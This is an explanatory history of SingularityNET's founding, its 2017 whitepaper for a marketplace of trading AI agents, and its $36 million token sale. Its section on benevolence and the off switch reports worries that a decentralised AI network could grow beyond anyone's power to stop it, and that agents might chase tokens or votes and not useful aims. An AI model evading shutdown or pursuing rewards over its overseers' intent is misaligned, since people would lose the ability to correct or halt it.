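# The founding of SingularityNET and its 2017 token sale

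## The founders, their earlier work and the first team

SingularityNET is an online marketplace where programmers offer artificial intelligence services and customers, including other programs, pay for them in a digital coin. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the roboticist David Hanson and the blockchain specialist Simone Giacomelli founded it in 2017. They hoped that many limited programs, by trading work with one another, would eventually form an intelligence as broad as a human's, owned by no single company. In December 2017 the project reported raising $36 million by selling its coin, some months before it expected the marketplace to be ready for customers.

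### The basic concepts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the breadth of human thinking. Narrow AI does one kind of job. In Verdict AI's *Hanson Robotics Bringing AI Development to the Masses*, Goertzel's examples of narrow AI were a program that plays the board game Go, another that drives a car and a third that checks for credit card fraud. Each may outdo people at its own task but be useless at the other two. Goertzel thinks a general system must be able to apply its knowledge in a field for which nobody programmed or trained it. He did much to spread the term AGI from the early 2000s. The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, a 2019 interview, credits him with coining it, but the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997.

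A blockchain is a list of transactions copied across many computers, which follow a fixed procedure to agree on new entries. Entries are added in batches called blocks. Each block includes a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain from that point on. Bitcoin uses a blockchain to record payments. Ethereum, a blockchain that went live in 2015, can also store and run programs.

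Smart contracts are programs that carry out an agreement, such as a payment, when its conditions are met. A customer might lock up a sum in a smart contract, which releases the money once the seller has delivered. Lee, in *This company wants to grow AI by using blockchain*, gave the usual argument for them, that the parties need neither a middleman nor much trust in each other. That holds for the payment, but it is harder for a contract to check whether an AI service did its job well. The Innovator's *Will Blockchain Help Democratize And Improve AI?* (2017) explained that SingularityNET's founders wanted AI programs to use smart contracts to exchange work, agree on its value and pay each other automatically. The founders chose Ethereum for the first version.

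A token is a unit of value that a smart contract tracks. Almost anyone can write such a contract, so creating a new token costs very little. In a token sale, also called an initial coin offering (ICO), a project creates a supply of tokens and sells them to the public to raise money. Buyers can spend the tokens on the project's network, if the project builds one, or sell them to somebody else. They do not normally get shares in a company. SingularityNET intended its token for buying and selling AI services and for voting on how to run the network, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017). It named the token AGI after artificial general intelligence, which it hoped to bring about.

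### Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog

The idea of a network of cooperating AIs is much older than Ethereum. Goertzel was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1966 to American parents. By his own account, he earned a doctorate in mathematics at Temple University in 1989 and then taught mathematics, computer science and cognitive science at universities in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In the mid-1990s he took up a proposal by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that the mind is a society of agents. In Minsky's account, each agent has limited intelligence, and thinking results from their interaction.

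Goertzel liked Minsky's picture but thought it left out emergence, the patterns that belong to a whole network and not to any single member. He told The Jim Rutt Show that he cared as much about emergence as about the skills of individual agents, and that Minsky had no taste for it in theories of the mind.

With Webmind, which ran from 1998 to 2001, Goertzel planned to spread varied agents across the internet, give each some kind of intelligent processing to do, and have them coordinate until the network as a whole showed an intelligence of its own. He was chief technology officer of the company, Webmind Inc. in New York. It produced prototypes that he still remembered with pride in 2019, but it never became a successful business and ran out of money when the dotcom boom collapsed.

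In 2001 Goertzel founded Novamente LLC, which sold software and services built on his AGI work, according to Voices in AI's *Episode 103*. Rise of AI's *Dr. Benjamin Goertzel* lists him as chief executive, chairman and chief scientist at Novamente and at a sister firm, Biomind, both in the Washington area, before he moved to Hong Kong in 2011. Alongside the commercial work, he began a new AGI program, the Novamente Cognition Engine. Much of its code later went into OpenCog, an open-source project that Goertzel had chaired for about nine years by the time of the token sale.

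OpenCog integrated its parts much more tightly than Webmind did. Its central shared memory, the Atomspace, is a web of nodes and links that stand for things and the relations between them. Some nodes and links have a numerical truth value, which indicates how far the system should rely on them, and an attention value, which indicates how much they matter at the moment. Several algorithms read and rewrite this web at the same time. One draws inferences from uncertain premises, another evolves small programs by trial and selection, and a third spreads attention values through the web. Neural networks can add what they recognise in images or sound.

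The arrangement is meant to produce what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. When one algorithm gets stuck, the others can access its unfinished work and help. If the reasoning algorithm runs out of useful inferences, evolutionary learning may supply new candidates. If a neural network cannot identify an object in a video, the reasoning algorithm can try an analogy. This works only if the designers choose the algorithms carefully and fit them to one another.

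SingularityNET moved back towards Webmind's design. Its programs can send each other requests through a simple interface and pay for the answers without knowing how the other programs work. Goertzel described the network to Rutt as a society of minds that is also an economy of minds, where payments show which members are doing valuable work. Such a network is far easier for outsiders to join than OpenCog, but it gives up the close mutual help on which OpenCog's design depends. Goertzel did not claim that trade alone would replace that help. In Bitcoin Magazine's *Creating a Blockchain-Based Network of Interoperable Artificial Intelligences*, he said that the network would not remove the need for basic work on reasoning, learning and memory, but would give that work a setting where it could have quick effects. OpenCog was meant to fill the gap. A project description on LittleSis, a public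 database of ties between people and organisations, gives its role as a general-intelligence core for the network's other agents.

This account of SingularityNET's origins is Goertzel's own, given in retrospect, and Rutt was not a hostile interviewer, since he was an adviser to SingularityNET. But the main claim looks sound, because Goertzel published a book called *Creating Internet Intelligence* in 2001, 16 years before the token sale.

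### Hanson, Giacomelli and the start of the project

Goertzel recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) that he and Hanson came together partly through a shared love of the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Hanson had worked as a sculptor and robot design consultant and had founded Human Emulation Robotics before building up Hanson Robotics, which makes robots with lifelike faces. Their organisations were already working together in 2013 and 2014, when a Hong Kong government grant paid six programmers to develop OpenCog for toy robots that could learn and show personalities. In a note on the grant, which LittleSis reproduces, Goertzel lists Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Novamente and Hanson Robotics among the partners. All three also funded OpenCog, as did a foundation of the financier Jeffrey Epstein.

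By 2017 Goertzel had been chief scientist at Hanson Robotics for about two years and led the software team behind its best-known robot, Sophia. Hanson therefore brought a working company with a practical use for the marketplace, and a robot that attracted press coverage. Goertzel told Lee that the company had built cloud software to supply its robots with intelligence and now wanted to extend it by letting any developer add an AI that Sophia or other robots could use. Lee reported SingularityNET as a new project of Hanson Robotics. This origin is more modest than the one in the Rutt interview, but the two accounts are compatible, since Goertzel had had the idea for twenty years and Hanson Robotics gave him a reason to build it.

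Goertzel told Bitcoin Magazine that he and Hanson were fundamentally motivated by transhumanism, the aim of using technology to radically change the human condition, for instance by extending life or building minds far beyond our own. He also insisted that the network would serve corporate customers and become a large and lucrative business.

Neither man was a blockchain engineer. That expertise came from Giacomelli, the founder of an Italian blockchain firm called Vulpem, or Vulpem Ventures, whom The Innovator named as SingularityNET's third co-founder. The firm's age is uncertain. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, a review for investors written by Davids, Jedd and Tartakovsky before the sale, credited Vulpem with building custom blockchains since 2014 and with direct work on Bitcoin's core code. But according to pretalx's conference biography *Marco Argentieri*, Argentieri, a Bitcoin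 developer on the SingularityNET team, co-founded Vulpem Ventures in 2017. The earlier date may refer to work its members did before they formed the company. Argentieri, for example, had helped launch Italy's first Bitcoin cash machine in 2013, according to BTC Prague's *Marco Argentieri*.

No founding date is on record, but the evidence suggests that the project began in mid-2017. In a post on the token sale that December, Goertzel credited the result to new collaborators and "6 months of hard work", which would have started in about June (*SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*). He was referring to publicity, fundraising, token design and legal drafting, so he and Hanson may have discussed the plan earlier. Goertzel presented the project as newly launched at the Switch conference in Singapore, some time after June, and the trade press was covering it by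 October.

### The founding bodies and the team

Four organisations formed the SingularityNET Foundation, the non-profit that was to run the network, according to Built on Cardano's *SingularityNET*, a summary of the project's papers. The OpenCog Foundation supplied open-source AI software and the researchers who knew it. Hanson Robotics supplied the robots, and Novamente supplied consultants who had built AI for paying clients. Vulpem supplied the blockchain engineering and, as Davids and colleagues noted, some knowledge of how to structure a token sale.

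Goertzel chaired the first of the four founding bodies, was chief scientist of the second and had founded the third. Only Vulpem, the fourth, came from outside his circle.

The same holds for much of the staff. This was the core of the team in late 2017, with roles and careers mainly as Davids and colleagues gave them:

| Person | Role | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | Chief executive and chief scientist | Webmind, Novamente, OpenCog, Hanson Robotics |
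| David Hanson | Chairman and robotics lead | Hanson Robotics |
| Simone Giacomelli | Co-founder, blockchain | Vulpem |
| Cassio Pennachin | Chief technology officer | Founder of the software firms Vetta Technologies and Vetta Labs |
| Marco Argentieri | Blockchain development | Bitcoin projects in Italy, Vulpem |
| Mitchell Loureiro | Marketing lead | Steemit; token sales for Santiment and Decentraland |
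| Eddie Monroe | Research scientist | Nearly 11 years at Novamente |
| Linas Vepstas | AI researcher | About 10 years at OpenCog, over three at Hanson Robotics |
| Anton Kolonin | Software development | Aigents, his own AI project; several software companies |

Monroe and Vepstas had each spent about a decade on Goertzel's projects. The team's newer skills were in blockchains and selling tokens. Loureiro stood out here because he had led the token sale of Decentraland, a virtual world on Ethereum, and was vice-president of marketing at Steemit, a blogging site that pays its writers in tokens. Davids and colleagues published their review on Steemit, where anyone could post. They found no lawyer on the team, which took advice from outside firms.

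The advisers included Trent McConaghy, founder of the blockchain database network IPDB, and Sergei Sergienko, chief executive of the blockchain company Chronobank. Jim Rutt had been chief technology officer of the information company Thomson Reuters and sat on the board of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems.

SingularityNET said it had about 50 AI developers and 10 blockchain developers. That count probably includes people who already worked for the founding organizations, since Built on Cardano describes those organizations as bringing their AI developers with them. Even so, a team of that size with years of shared code was unusual for a token sale in 2017, when many projects had little more than a website and a plan.

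### Offices and legal seat

The executives worked from Hong Kong, Goertzel's home since 2011, while developers worked in Ethiopia and Brazil. Accounts of the project disagree about whether the foundation's legal seat was Dutch or Swiss, mostly because it later moved. According to a February 2024 press release, Newsfile Corp.'s *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners* (2024), the foundation relocated from Amsterdam to Zug, a Swiss town that has attracted many blockchain companies. The seat was probably Dutch at the time of the token sale, but the release is publicity rather than a company register entry, and it doesn't say when the foundation began in Amsterdam.

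## What the November 2017 whitepaper proposed

Goertzel, Giacomelli, Hanson, Pennachin and Argentieri wrote the founding document, *SingularityNET: A decentralized, open market and inter-network for AIs*, which is 51 pages long and dated 16 November 2017. The team published a second version, Whitepaper 2.0, in February 2019. Whitepapers for token sales in 2017 were part engineering plan and part sales brochure, and buyers often had little other information. On 29 November 2017, singnet, a user of the slide-sharing site Speaker Deck, posted *SingularityNETのWhite Paperを読み解く*, a long Japanese guide that follows the original paper's mechanism closely.

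### The problem

The founders' first complaint about existing AI was that the tools did not work together. A firm with a good speech recogniser and a firm with a good translation program had no standard way to connect the two, and Giacomelli told Bitcoin Magazine that AI was "very fragmented and narrowly trained". Their second complaint, as singnet summarised it, was that a few large companies kept the data and the best models to themselves, while most other companies needed AI but could not hire the people to build it. Programmers had put plenty of free AI code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but a business without engineers could not use it, and the programmers had no easy way to find paying customers.

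The whitepaper proposed a single market to fix both problems. Developers would offer computing time, datasets and the services of trained models, and customers would buy them through a simple interface without needing to understand the code. Ordinary people could sell their data too. The Innovator reported that the network would trace any benefit a company got from the data to the person who supplied it, and reward that person.

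The founders expected to compete with the cloud AI services of IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Goertzel argued that no company could match the combined cleverness of developers in every country. The plan also relied on network effects: more agents make a market more useful to buyers, and more buyers attract more agents. These effects favour companies that already have customers, as the cloud companies did in 2017. To offset this advantage, the founders planned to stock the market with their own agents from the first day, according to the draft that Bitcoin Magazine saw.

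### How one agent hires another

In the whitepaper, an agent is an AI program connected to the network that can offer, buy and sell services. When a developer connects a new agent, computers called root nodes send it a list of the other agents, a copy of the blockchain, and smart contract templates with instructions, so the developer doesn't have to write contracts.

The agent must then advertise its service, listing the price and the data formats it accepts and returns. All advertisements use one shared list of service categories, so that a term such as "image captioning" has the same meaning across programs written by different people. A smart contract keeps the register of advertisements, and agents that have bought a service report whether the seller still exists and does what it advertised.

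SingularityNET's early published code has functions for joining the network, advertising, withdrawing an advertisement and finding providers. Once two agents agree on terms, the terms go into a signed description that neither can change. The AI runs on its owner's server rather than on the blockchain, which handles the search, the agreement and the payment.

Goertzel's example is a translation agent that needs help with a picture. Suppose a customer offers 50 AGI tokens for the translation of a repair manual (all the prices here are invented). The agent can handle the text, but one page has a photograph that needs a caption. It searches the register, finds three vision agents that charge 2, 3 and 5 tokens, and chooses the one that charges 3. A smart contract locks up the 3 tokens and releases them when the vision agent returns a caption. The translation agent rates the work, finishes the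 manual and collects 50 tokens, of which it keeps 47, less its running costs. The vision agent may in turn have paid 1 of its 3 tokens to a program that recognises machine parts. The customer deals only with the translation agent and need not know about the others.

The choice among the three vision agents is partly random. By default, agents with a better record are more likely to appear in a search, although a user can rewrite the matching rule. Presumably the randomness is meant to let new agents with no record get a first job.

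The documentation for the early code gives a larger example, in which an agent summarises documents for a company. The agent writes the text summary and assembles the final product itself, but buys in face recognition, the extraction of names and objects, video summarising and help deciding which sense of an ambiguous word is meant.

Every entry on Ethereum costs a fee, which could easily exceed the price of a small job like captioning a photograph. The founders were already considering a move to a blockchain that could carry more traffic, according to singnet. The team also planned to write contract rules in a form that OpenCog's reasoning software could process, so that someone could prove mathematically that a contract would behave as intended. Such a proof would cover only the contract, not whether the caption described the photograph.

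The AGI token was the main means of payment but not the only one. The whitepaper encouraged agents to pay each other in services, which would tie them more closely together. It also let developers build secondary tokens with steadier prices for large customers who needed to predict their costs. Both ideas were sensible for users, but they gave users less reason to hold the AGI token, which was awkward for a project about to sell it to the public.

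### Ratings and stakes

The design relied on reputation to keep bad agents from getting work. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis* describes two scores. An agent's rating reputation depends on how it compares with other agents, including on whether it delivers on time. Its staking reputation depends on how many AGI tokens its owner has committed to it, so an owner can buy more of it. An agent that does badly loses part of its stake.

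Walters's late 2020 *SingularityNET (AGI) Review* adds that agents rate each transaction 0 or 1, and that a completed and paid job counts as a 1 unless someone rates it otherwise. These details may belong to a later version of the design. If the founders intended them from the start, the default was generous, since it would count indifferent customers as satisfied.

The obvious way to cheat is a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. The owner of a poor vision agent could set up 100 fake customers and have each buy a caption for 3 tokens and leave a top rating. All 300 tokens would return to the owner, who would lose only the transaction fees.

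Whitepaper 1.0 did not settle this, and its authors kept working on it. In *A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces*, Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2019) weighted each rating by the size of the payment behind it and simulated markets to find the conditions in which honest traders would be safe from scams and get fair scores. Weighting stops people from inflating a score with worthless purchases, but it does much less to stop them from cycling payments through their own accounts. *Anduin* (2026), a proposal for rating services that AI agents buy, describes this tactic and cites a measurement that shifting a median reputation in active marketplaces costs $0.0027. The open registries for AI agents that have run on Ethereum since January 2026 have a similar weakness. According to *AgentValve* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found that feedback there rarely came with evidence of any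 underlying interaction.

SingularityNET's design let anyone open another account, the same feature that makes those systems easy to cheat. The threat of losing a stake would make fraud more expensive, but only if somebody detected it.

### Votes and the foundation

The whitepaper called the network a "decentralized self-organizing cooperative". Walters compares this to a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose members vote through smart contracts instead of appointing managers. In SingularityNET's version, both money and conduct would count in the voting.

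The voting formula in singnet adds two terms. The first is based on the logarithm of the number of AGI tokens that an owner's agents hold. The second rises with those agents' reputation and their benefit rank, a separate score for socially useful work, and includes a correction that prevents owners from gaining votes by splitting one well-regarded agent into several.

The logarithm greatly reduces the advantage of owning more tokens. If the base is 10 and reputation is ignored, an owner with 1,000 tokens gets 3 votes and an owner with 1,000,000 gets 6. Under the usual rule of one vote per token, the richer owner would have 1,000 times as many votes rather than twice as many. But the richer owner could split the million tokens evenly among 1,000 accounts that look unrelated. Each account would get 3 votes, for a total of 3,000. A logarithmic rule therefore works only if the network can tell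 which accounts belong to the same person, which is difficult on a public blockchain without identity checks.

*SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis* adds that an agent needed both a high staking reputation and a high rating reputation to take part in governance. That would exclude rich newcomers, but also good developers with little money. The founders and their foundation were to hold about a quarter of all the tokens. Goertzel knew the danger of concentrated ownership. He said in VentureBeat's *SingularityNET CEO says we need to democratize AI to survive it* that Bitcoin and Ethereum "are oligopolies too", because a few large holders control those markets.

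At first, the board of the SingularityNET Foundation would lead the network's overall design and daily running, and members would have little part in governing. Outside overseers would check its ethics and its service to the public. Token holders would get voting rights later, and Invest in Blockchain's summary of the whitepaper gives full democracy as the eventual aim. The board would hand over control once the network had enough users and activity. This was reasonable, since a handful of early users could not run such a system and might be easy to bribe. The plan also seems to have let the board decide when to give up power.

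### Benefit tasks

The founders wanted part of the network's capacity to be used for work that no customer would pay for. In The Innovator, Goertzel gave the examples of analysing biomedical data and helping to educate children in developing countries. He and his co-founders thought companies answerable to ordinary shareholders were less likely to take on such work.

Agents would choose the work in two votes. Those with a benefit rank above a set level, called benefit deciders, would first vote on which kinds of service counted as good for people. All agents would then vote on whether the network should accept the result. An agent that did recognised work would earn AGI tokens and a higher benefit rank, which would bring it more votes and a better chance of ordinary jobs. Agents with a low benefit rank would face penalties.

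If a clinic cannot afford the 50 tokens to have a malaria study translated, the network pays the translation agent's usual fee, provided the voters have recognised malaria research as a benefit task. The best feature of the scheme is that the agent's developer needs no charitable motive.

The selection of voters is weaker. Benefit ranks depend on a definition of benefit, so the foundation would presumably have had to decide first what counted as one. After that, the agents that ranked well under the existing definition would decide whether to change it. Developers of medical AI, for example, might see little reason to vote for education. The second vote is a check on this, but it comes after those agents have set the agenda.

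Funding for the charitable work was also uncertain, because it depended on the network's commercial activity. Goertzel said that profit from corporate customers would go towards AI for global good. The network could also pay rewards from tokens it had set aside, but those would be worth little unless people had a use for them.

### The argument that trade leads to AGI

So far this is a plan for a marketplace, and it could have succeeded or failed as one. The larger hope rested on four claims:

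1. AI agents will trade services with one another.
2. Trade will teach them to combine their skills well.
3. Enough combination will produce general intelligence.
4. An AI raised on widely useful work is likelier to be benevolent.

The 2017 forecast that agents would trade was bold, and it has held up well. *Anduin* draws on 157 continuous days of payments on x402, which it calls the largest marketplace for AI agents. Programs there choose and pay for online services, often less than a cent at a time, to finish tasks people have given them. This is still some way from long chains of agents hiring one another, but agents are already buying services.

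It is less clear whether trade teaches agents to combine. If a cheap caption spoils the repair manual, the customer might give the translation agent a lower rating, and the agent would lose work until it picked a better partner. Over thousands of jobs, good partnerships would earn more than bad ones. *Economy of Minds* (2026) tests a similar idea in a system where agents bid for the right to act, pay each other, and gain or lose wealth according to the final result. Its findings suggest that such an economy can organise agents into a capable group without a central controller.

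That result is encouraging for the founders' view, but the experiment had a reward tied to the outcome of the task, which an open market lacks. SingularityNET would have had to rely on ratings from customers, who may be careless, mistaken or fake. Selecting partners is also different from learning from them. When the translation agent buys a caption, it does not gain the ability to write the next one unless its developer has built it to learn from what it buys.

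The whitepaper's most important claim, that combining agents yields general intelligence, was also its least supported. WIRED, which according to Bitcoin Magazine called SingularityNET "the most tech-hype idea of the year", doubted in its 2017 article that human-level AI would arise this way any time soon. The repair manual example shows one reason for doubt. The translation agent sends photographs to a vision agent because a programmer foresaw photographs. For a problem nobody foresaw, some part of the network must work out which skills are needed and in what order. A program that could do this for any problem would already have much of the general intelligence that the trading was supposed to produce.

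Goertzel answered that fundamental research would continue alongside the market, much of it in OpenCog. This makes the plan more believable, but it also changes the claim. If researchers must first invent general reasoning, the market is a good place to use AGI and perhaps improve it, but trade no longer creates it. Readers at the time noticed the ambiguity. In the Japanese guide, singnet asked whether putting OpenCog on the network meant that no human would design the overall architecture, which would instead organise itself through countless contracts between agents.

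The idea has since found more support. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general. It compares them to people who form corporations or trade in financial markets, where prices combine what each trader knows. The comparison only partly supports Goertzel's argument, because the members of a corporation are already generally intelligent before they join. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the language models behind today's agents, whose breadth comes mainly from training single large networks on huge amounts of data and very little from trade between narrow programs. Connecting such models is a likelier route to AGI than connecting the programs available in 2017, but the whitepaper's argument did not assume components that were already this general.

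### Benevolence and the off switch

The founders argued that AI could become benevolent because its values would depend on the work through which it developed. An AI developed for advertising or weapons would take on its owners' aims, while one that developed by serving all kinds of people, with extra pay for benefit tasks, would learn to be useful to everyone. SingularityNET described the rewards and penalties as a way to give agents their own incentive to become the kind of AI humanity would want.

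Much of this proposal assumes that useful behaviour is a sign of good aims. Hadfield (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, points out that training routinely leaves modern agents' goals opaque, so nobody can be sure what they are optimising. An agent that earns tokens from malaria research may be pursuing the tokens, or the votes that come with a high benefit rank. Most of the network's work would also be whatever customers chose to buy, and Walters worried that an open market would let any anonymous person or group buy powerful AI services. An AI that serves malicious customers as well as everyone else is not benevolent just because it serves a broad public.

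Goertzel later put the claim more cautiously in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), as a hypothesis that a democratic, decentralised basis would make advanced ethical systems more likely to emerge. He said that flexibility and the capacity for reflection linked the two. He also said that publishing the code would not be enough, because an AI's power comes from code, data and experience together. This describes the problem fairly but is not yet evidence that decentralisation solves it.

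The most serious objection is that if the hypothesis is wrong, nobody is in a position to switch the network off. A company can try to switch off its own AI if it turns out badly, but the network has no owner. The founders saw the lack of an owner as a virtue because it meant that no government or corporation could seize control. Walters asked what a self-sustaining network might do if it became smarter than people and no longer needed their help.

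Part of Goertzel's reply was that the alternative was worse. He told VentureBeat that AI already had "a complete oligopoly of data and AI processing power", and that capitalist economies naturally led to this unless somebody built something to resist it. On this view, the choice is between an AI that answers to a few firms and one that answers to many people, and an off switch helps little if the wrong people control it. The other part of his reply was the design itself, which included benefit votes, penalties and outside overseers.

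The comparison with big companies is a reason to want wider control of AI, but more people could share control without giving up the ability to stop AI. A public body, or several acting jointly, could hold that power. The penalties would work only on agents that still needed customers and tokens.

The danger would have been slight in the early years, when the foundation ran the network and the AI programs ran on servers that their owners could unplug. As the plan succeeded, the board would hand over to the members and agents would spread across thousands of machines in many countries, so an emergency stop would be hardest to carry out once the network was capable enough to need one.

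## The December 2017 token sale

SingularityNET sold its token during a boom. Davies (2017), in *Bitcoin's Insane Rise Has Initial Coin Offerings Going Gangbusters*, wrote that token sales had raised more than $4 billion that year by 13 December. About a quarter of that went to startups building core technology, such as new kinds of blockchain, and companies that let machines exchange information also did well. *What Is the Proper Disclosure for an ICO* gives an estimate of $5.6 billion from 435 sales for the whole of 2017. That averages about $13 million per sale, a little over a third of what SingularityNET raised.

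### Sophia and the campaign

The founders used Hanson's robot, Sophia, to announce the sale. Vator reported that Sophia appeared in November 2017 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, with the title of "Chief Humanoid" at SingularityNET. *SingularityNET Announces Details of Token Sale*, publicity text that a Steemit user reposted, presented this as the first time a robot had asked people for money to expand its own intelligence. Sophia also starred in a promotional video. Inverse repeated the idea in its headline, *Sophia the Robot is Crowdfunding AI 'Global Brain' to Make Herself Smarter*.

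Marcello Mari, speaking for SingularityNET in VentureBeat's *SingularityNET talks collaborative AI as its token sale hits 400% oversubscription*, told a reporter that Sophia could not write a pitch "or even conceive the problem". He thought an AI that could decide what was best for its own brain was perhaps 15 years away.

By then Sophia was already controversial. Saudi Arabia had made the robot a citizen in October, and on 10 November The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* argued that it was doing "more harm than good" to public understanding of AI. Most of Sophia's conversation came from a simple decision tree, in which a given remark triggers a prepared reply. The robot combined these replies with face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by neural networks, and The Verge accepted that the result was more than a toy. Its main complaint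 was about how Sophia was presented. Hanson had told the talk show host Jimmy Fallon that the robot was "basically alive", which The Verge called grossly misleading.

Goertzel told The Verge it was "not ideal" that some people took Sophia for an AGI. But he expected AGI within five to ten years, so he thought believing it had already arrived was a smaller mistake than believing it would never arrive. He said that explaining his reasoning software to an audience didn't work, while a smiling robot face gave people the feeling that AGI might be near. He also said it was "obvious" what a startup gets out of massive international publicity.

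His argument about the smaller mistake does not hold for somebody deciding whether to buy tokens, who loses money by overrating the technology and nothing by ignoring it. It may still hold for the public's general attitude to AI.

The best-known attack came on 4 January 2018, two weeks after the sale, when Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of AI research, wrote on Twitter that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic, and suggested the name "Potemkin AI". Business Insider's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* printed his post, which also accused the outlet's technology desk of complicity in a scam. In a later post, which the Daily Dot quoted, LeCun said readers' comments showed "many people are being deceived" into thinking an animatronic puppet was intelligent.

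Goertzel, replying in Business Insider, denied ever having presented the robot as nearly as intelligent as a person. A chatbot handled its interviews, he explained, while its speech at the United Nations followed a fixed script, and at other times it ran OpenCog. He added that Facebook had no general intelligence either, and that LeCun had no grounds for calling Facebook's narrow AI real and Sophia's fake. He also attributed the criticism to jealousy and brought up Russian propaganda on Facebook, neither of which answers the charge.

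He was right that he had described the software openly, but far more people saw the talk shows than read his descriptions, and his chairman was telling those viewers something different.

The dispute is also relevant to what buyers thought they were funding, because the sale publicity stressed that SingularityNET was building on OpenCog. In a 2018 post on his own site, Goertzel wrote that most of Sophia's public appearances had used the script or the chatbot, and that OpenCog had become a stable real-time control system for the robot only in the few months before the post. Anyone who took Sophia's appearances in late 2017 for a demonstration of OpenCog was therefore probably watching a much simpler system.

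The project also told supporters that more than 50 companies, including Cisco and Huawei, were using OpenCog, and that their combined revenues exceeded $250 billion. But OpenCog was free software, so a company could use it without paying anybody or having any interest in the marketplace. *SingularityNet ICO Review*, an enthusiastic post on Steemit, gave a higher figure of over 100 companies.

### The terms

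Early in November, Goertzel told International Business Times that the project hoped to raise around $50 million by the end of the month. He said this was not final because the lawyers were still working out how to admit buyers from countries with different rules. By 28 November, the project had set a hard cap of $36 million and an opening date of 8 December. There was no minimum purchase. The sale would end after 24 days, or earlier if buyers took 500 million tokens or the project reached its cap.

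SingularityNET created one billion tokens in all. The table shows how they were divided, according to *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, with each share valued at the average sale price of 7.2 cents per token ($36 million divided by 500 million tokens).

| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers, public and private | 50% | 500 million | $36.0 million |
| Reward pool for the network | 20% | 200 million | $14.4 million |
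| Founders | 18% | 180 million | $13.0 million |
| SingularityNET Foundation | 8% | 80 million | $5.8 million |
| Campaign supporters | 4% | 40 million | $2.9 million |

The founders' tokens and the reward pool would vest in stages, so the founders could not sell all their tokens in the first week. This left 62% of the total supply free to circulate at the start. The sale price valued the whole supply at $72 million before the network had opened to customers.

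The 7.2 cents is an average, because the 500 million tokens included an unknown number that the project sold privately. CryptoSlate's *About SingularityNET* lists a price of 10 cents. At that price, $36 million would buy only 360 million tokens, and a discount for private buyers could explain the other 140 million. But the average is safer to use because the CryptoSlate listing is not very reliable. It also shows all one billion tokens on sale and the sale closing on the day it opened.

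Inverse reported in late November that the private deals were not yet final and that the public would get whatever remained. According to *SingularityNet ICO Review*, big institutional investors "scooped up a lot of the cap", but none of the accounts of the sale gives a figure.

VentureBeat reported how SingularityNET planned to spend the money. Business development would get 32%, or about $11.5 million, and network infrastructure 26%, or about $9.4 million. The remaining 42%, about $15.1 million, would pay for work on AI and on connecting it to household devices and other machines. The business development share included 5% of the total, or about $1.8 million, for projects of social benefit, which the whitepaper had emphasized heavily. The reward pool could add to that amount in tokens.

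Buyers in the public sale had to join the whitelist and prove who they were, through checks similar to those banks use to identify customers and catch money laundering. The project used software for a first screening and staff for a manual review.

Accredited-investor requirements seem to have been a further obstacle for Americans. The Steemit user who published the project's email to supporters, under the title *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, remarked that these requirements would keep many US citizens out of such sales. An accredited investor is roughly someone with a net worth of at least $1 million or an income of $200,000 a year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The rule fit poorly with the project's promise to open AI to everybody, but US law left the project few alternatives if the token might count as a security.

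### 21 and 22 December

The project postponed the sale from 8 December to the second half of the month after nearly 10,000 people registered and named amounts totaling more than $150 million, about four times the cap. By the time the sale opened, the list had grown to more than 20,000 people and $361 million, ten times the cap.

Such figures are weak evidence of demand. Registrants entered an amount on a web page, about $18,000 on average, and had good reason to enter a high one in case the project allocated tokens in proportion to those amounts. Many of them failed or never finished the identity checks.

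According to the email to supporters, the project opened the sale on 21 December with a limit of 5 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) per person, and called the first 24 hours the Community Appreciation Period. It lifted the limit on 22 December, and buyers bought the remaining tokens in 66 seconds.

The project gave a different account in a press release the same day, headlined "SingularityNET Raises $36 Million in 60 Seconds" (reprinted in FinSMEs, 2017). It said that it had sold all the available tokens less than 60 seconds after opening the sale to the public.

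The email is the more believable of the two because it is more specific and makes the project look slightly less impressive. The sale's code also supports it. *sample crowdsale*, a published package of sale contracts with two security audits by the firm ZK Labs, includes a contract with a fixed purchase limit for the first 24 hours and identifies it as the one SingularityNET used. A day-long limit would make little sense for a sale meant to last a minute.

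The release is partly correct if "available" meant the tokens left over from the first day, but its headline is wrong. Thousands of people had bought tokens the previous day and private investors had bought theirs separately, so the last minute brought in only part of the $36 million. The headline's claim still spread. Crowdfund Insider's *Fastest ICO Ever* reported $36 million "in just 60 seconds", and the outlet's *SingularityNet Partners With Singapore Fintech NR Capital* gave the time as 66 seconds the following month.

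The two documents also give different figures for the number of buyers, more than 4,000 in the email and 5,000 in the release, but these are probably compatible. According to the release, screening "reduced the pool of contributors to 5,000", which sounds like the number of people allowed to buy. The email counts participants, so about 5,000 people may have passed screening and somewhat over 4,000 of them gone on to buy.

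If 4,000 to 5,000 people had each bought the full 5 ether on the first day, they would have spent 20,000 to 25,000 ether, or $16 million to $20 million at the 21 December price of roughly $800. The first day must have raised less than that, since some people would have bought less than the limit and others came only on the second day. At least $16 million therefore came from private buyers and the final 66 seconds together. The payments to the sale contract are still on Ethereum's public record, and adding them up would show the split.

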